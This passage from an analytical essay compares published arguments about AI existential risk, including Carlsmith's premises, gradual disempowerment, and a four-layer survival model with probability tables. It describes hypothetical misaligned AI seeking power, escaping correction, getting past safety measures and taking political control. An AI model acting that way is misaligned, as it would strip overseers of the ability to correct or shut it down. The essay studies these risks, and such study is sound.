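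Unemployment might produce pressure for a ban, too, but Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example in which fear of unrest among workers led to a permanent ban on automating a whole kind of work. Their closest example is New Jersey, where an old law inspired partly by worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that protests by workers in one country do little to change policy in another. That supports the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect competition to punish countries that limit AI, but it is not strong evidence, because no earlier technology threatened nearly all work at once.

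The precautionary principle, a common tool of regulation, is also hard to apply to gradual harms. It says, roughly, that decision-makers should avoid any policy with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh applies it to AI in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). According to Cappelen and colleagues, she finds it hard to use against accumulative risks because no single development raises the danger by much. A regulator can refuse to approve a system that could design a pathogen, but there may be no comparable moment to intervene as companies replace their managers with AI one by one.

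In return, the weaker versions of the argument don't require AI to be as capable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could become an existential risk without reaching human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues describe "supernumerosity", in which millions of systems about as capable as humans run much of the economy and many weapons. Evidence that AI progress was slowing would greatly weaken the case for a single all-powerful system, but it would count much less against supernumerosity.

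### When people could dispute that the outcome is a catastrophe

Hardly anyone would deny that extinction is a catastrophe. But several of the weaker versions lead to futures in which billions of people are alive, and some may be comfortable. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

- extinction
- near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically smaller for thousands of years
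- loss of autonomy, in which AI is so dominant that people can't make meaningful choices or control their own destiny
- loss of control, in which AI has political control over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

Cappelen and colleagues count the first three as the destruction of humanity, but not loss of control alone. They even describe humanity surviving in a future where AI systems run the world government and leave people to flourish. Some people might worship the AI, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that religious people today don't think they are living in a nightmare.

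Carlsmith would probably count the same future as disempowerment, since nearly all humans would have lost their say in what happens to civilisation. He thinks there is a 95% chance that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The two works could therefore make identical predictions and still report different levels of risk.

Carlsmith rejects the hope that highly intelligent systems will all come to want what is truly good, because an AI programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. He finds other grounds for hope harder to assess. The systems that took over might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or might share some human values by default.

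Vredenburgh raised a different problem, that people might survive with very low well-being. Cappelen and colleagues conceded that their definition had left this out, but they doubted that it was likely. They asked why AI systems that controlled people and wanted their resources would stop at reducing them to subsistence. They assumed that AI systems would have to intend any long-term poverty under their control. The gradual accounts do not need that assumption, because an economy could stop producing affordable food when few customers could pay for it, even if no system had decided that people should be poor.

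Carlsmith is concerned with a loss of power that AI systems impose on people, but consent can also make it hard to tell whether a loss was imposed. Suppose that voters in 60 countries approve AI management of the economy in fair elections, the other countries follow because they can't compete, and after 40 years nobody can reverse the decision. Some people chose this, others merely tolerated it, and anyone born later had no vote, so it isn't clear whether the loss of power was imposed or humanity chose it.

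Disagreement about whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe changes the risk estimate. Suppose the 15% risk in futures without a decisive advantage comes from a 20% chance of permanent disempowerment and a 75% chance that such disempowerment would be a catastrophe. A reader who accepts the 20% but replaces the 75% with 25% gets a 5% risk for those futures, and the total risk falls from 30% to 22%. New evidence about AI could not settle this disagreement, because it is about what makes a future good.

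### Routes that fail together

Having several routes to catastrophe seems to strengthen the argument. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if a disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Carlsmith's six premises form a conjunctive model, and the EA Forum's example of a disjunctive one comes from Soares. Adding a condition can only lower the probability of disaster in a conjunctive model and can only raise it in a disjunctive one.

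The versions in the first table combine the two. A catastrophe needs only one route to succeed, but each route has several steps, and the routes may share some of them. Suppose each of the five routes has a 4% chance of success in a future without a decisive advantage. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on how correlated their outcomes are.

| Connection between the routes | Chance that at least one succeeds | Total risk, including futures with an advantage |
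|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 18.5% | 32.8% |
| All require correction to fail, which has a 20% chance, and then each has a 20% chance | 13.4% | 28.8% |
| All require correction to fail, which has a 5% chance, and then each has an 80% chance | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Each route is equally likely in all three rows, but having five routes instead of one adds very little risk if the same safeguard stops them all. In the last row, the four extra routes raise the probability only from 4% to 5%. The long list would then mostly describe different things that could happen after people had already failed to control AI.

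Correcting misaligned AI blocks some routes to catastrophe better than others. It directly blocks aggregate power-seeking. It also blocks influence-seeking if people act before they depend too heavily on the systems, and it could remove a misaligned system before a war or pandemic gave it an opportunity. It is less reliable against an AI with human allies, because the people responsible for correction may be its allies. It does little against gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, since every AI system might be doing what its users asked.

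Gradual disempowerment therefore probably adds more to the total probability of catastrophe than any other equally likely route. A reader who expects people to be good at catching misbehaving systems has reason to lower the estimates for several routes together, but little reason to lower this one. But people could also deny more easily that this route's outcome was a catastrophe, so it adds a lot only for readers who think losing influence is very bad in itself.

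A competent government willing to limit AI might block all five routes, including the gradual one, while incompetence or a bitter rivalry between countries might open them all. The routes could also make one another more likely. Kasirzadeh, for example, treats the economy, politics and the military as connected systems in which trouble in one spreads to the others. Mass unemployment might bring to power a reckless leader who then gives AI control of the army. Such links can raise the probability of each route, but they also make it more likely that several succeed in the same futures. The total probability that humanity permanently loses its power is therefore lower than the sum of the probabilities of the routes.

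Correcting small failures might even make a large one more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety measure stops it, so nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, people might have banned the technology in time. Cappelen and colleagues recommend that safety researchers also prepare to use any accidents or near-accidents to build support for a ban. They do not conclude that people should allow accidents, since one accident may hardly change the chance of a ban.

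### An argument with only two premises

The argument in *AI Survival Stories* has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. One system might have them or millions might have them together, so the argument neither assumes a decisive advantage nor rules one out. Cappelen and colleagues also do not specify whether the destruction would come from weapons, a virus, gradual economic disempowerment or something else.

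They ask instead how humanity could survive, and describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too difficult, and nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: people build it, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

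Cappelen and colleagues treat these as four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so they multiply each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. They give several examples of numbers readers might use.

| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
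| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Expects alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Expects a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the risk is at least about 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, extremely powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving. Keeping the total risk below 5% then requires alignment and oversight together to have more than a 75% chance of success.

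This approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain what will save humanity, whereas the conjunctive models put it on people who predict a disaster. The number of means of survival listed can bias this method, as the number of steps can bias Carlsmith's. A longer list lowers the estimated risk if each means gets a moderate chance, but leaving one out makes the estimate too high.

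When several routes to disaster share a cause, the total risk is smaller than if they were independent, but when several safeguards share a weakness, it is larger. Four independent layers that each have a 50% chance of failing will all fail 6.25% of the time, but if the same weakness defeats all four, they will all fail 50% of the time. Cappelen and colleagues use conditional probabilities, which avoids underestimating the risk only if readers reconsider each layer given that the earlier ones failed. They call the challenges to the four layers structurally independent, but later say that the challenges to alignment and oversight partly overlap. For example, AI systems in serious conflict with people would be hard both to align and to supervise.

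This shorter argument still has the three problems that come from dropping a decisive advantage. The political uncertainty now affects the chance of a ban, and the uncertain link between bad goals and disaster affects the chances of alignment and oversight. The definition of destruction, which excludes loss of control, now determines which outcomes count as catastrophes. Someone who thinks that a world ruled by AI would be a catastrophe even if people flourished should therefore expect a higher risk than the paper's method gives.

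The 5% in *AI Survival Stories* and Carlsmith's original 5% measure different risks. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070 and includes permanent loss of control, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and exclude it. Carlsmith calls an estimate based on his premises a lower bound, because AI systems could cause a catastrophe without making all six true. Dung, whose own argument assumes that people will build AI capable of disempowering humanity, objected that Cappelen and colleagues' four-layer method gives only an upper bound, because there may be other ways to survive.

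Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle but doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you list the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, missing a few strange ones probably won't put you far wrong. But that estimate relies on experience of why friends miss parties, and nobody has seen how a species survives the arrival of something more powerful than itself.

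Dung suggested another means of survival, a multipolar world in which aligned AI systems restrain the misaligned ones. This is directly relevant to the premise of a decisive advantage, and Cappelen and colleagues were happy to add it as a fifth layer. If it had a 50% chance of working when the others failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to about 3.1%.

They also sketched a simple model of why many systems might be safer than one. Suppose a superintelligent system has a 40% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 40% of them will be aligned, and if the systems bargain instead of fighting, people might be sure of surviving with about 40% of the world's resources. Most people would prefer that to a 40% chance of getting everything.

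The model is less reassuring if the systems fight, or if a few misaligned ones could destroy humanity before the others stopped them. It also assumes that the aligned systems are as capable as the rest. If making a system safe halved its strength, the aligned 40% would hold a quarter of the total power, and people might get only about a quarter of the resources. Cappelen and colleagues therefore think it is hard to say whether one dominant system or many rivals would be safer for humanity.
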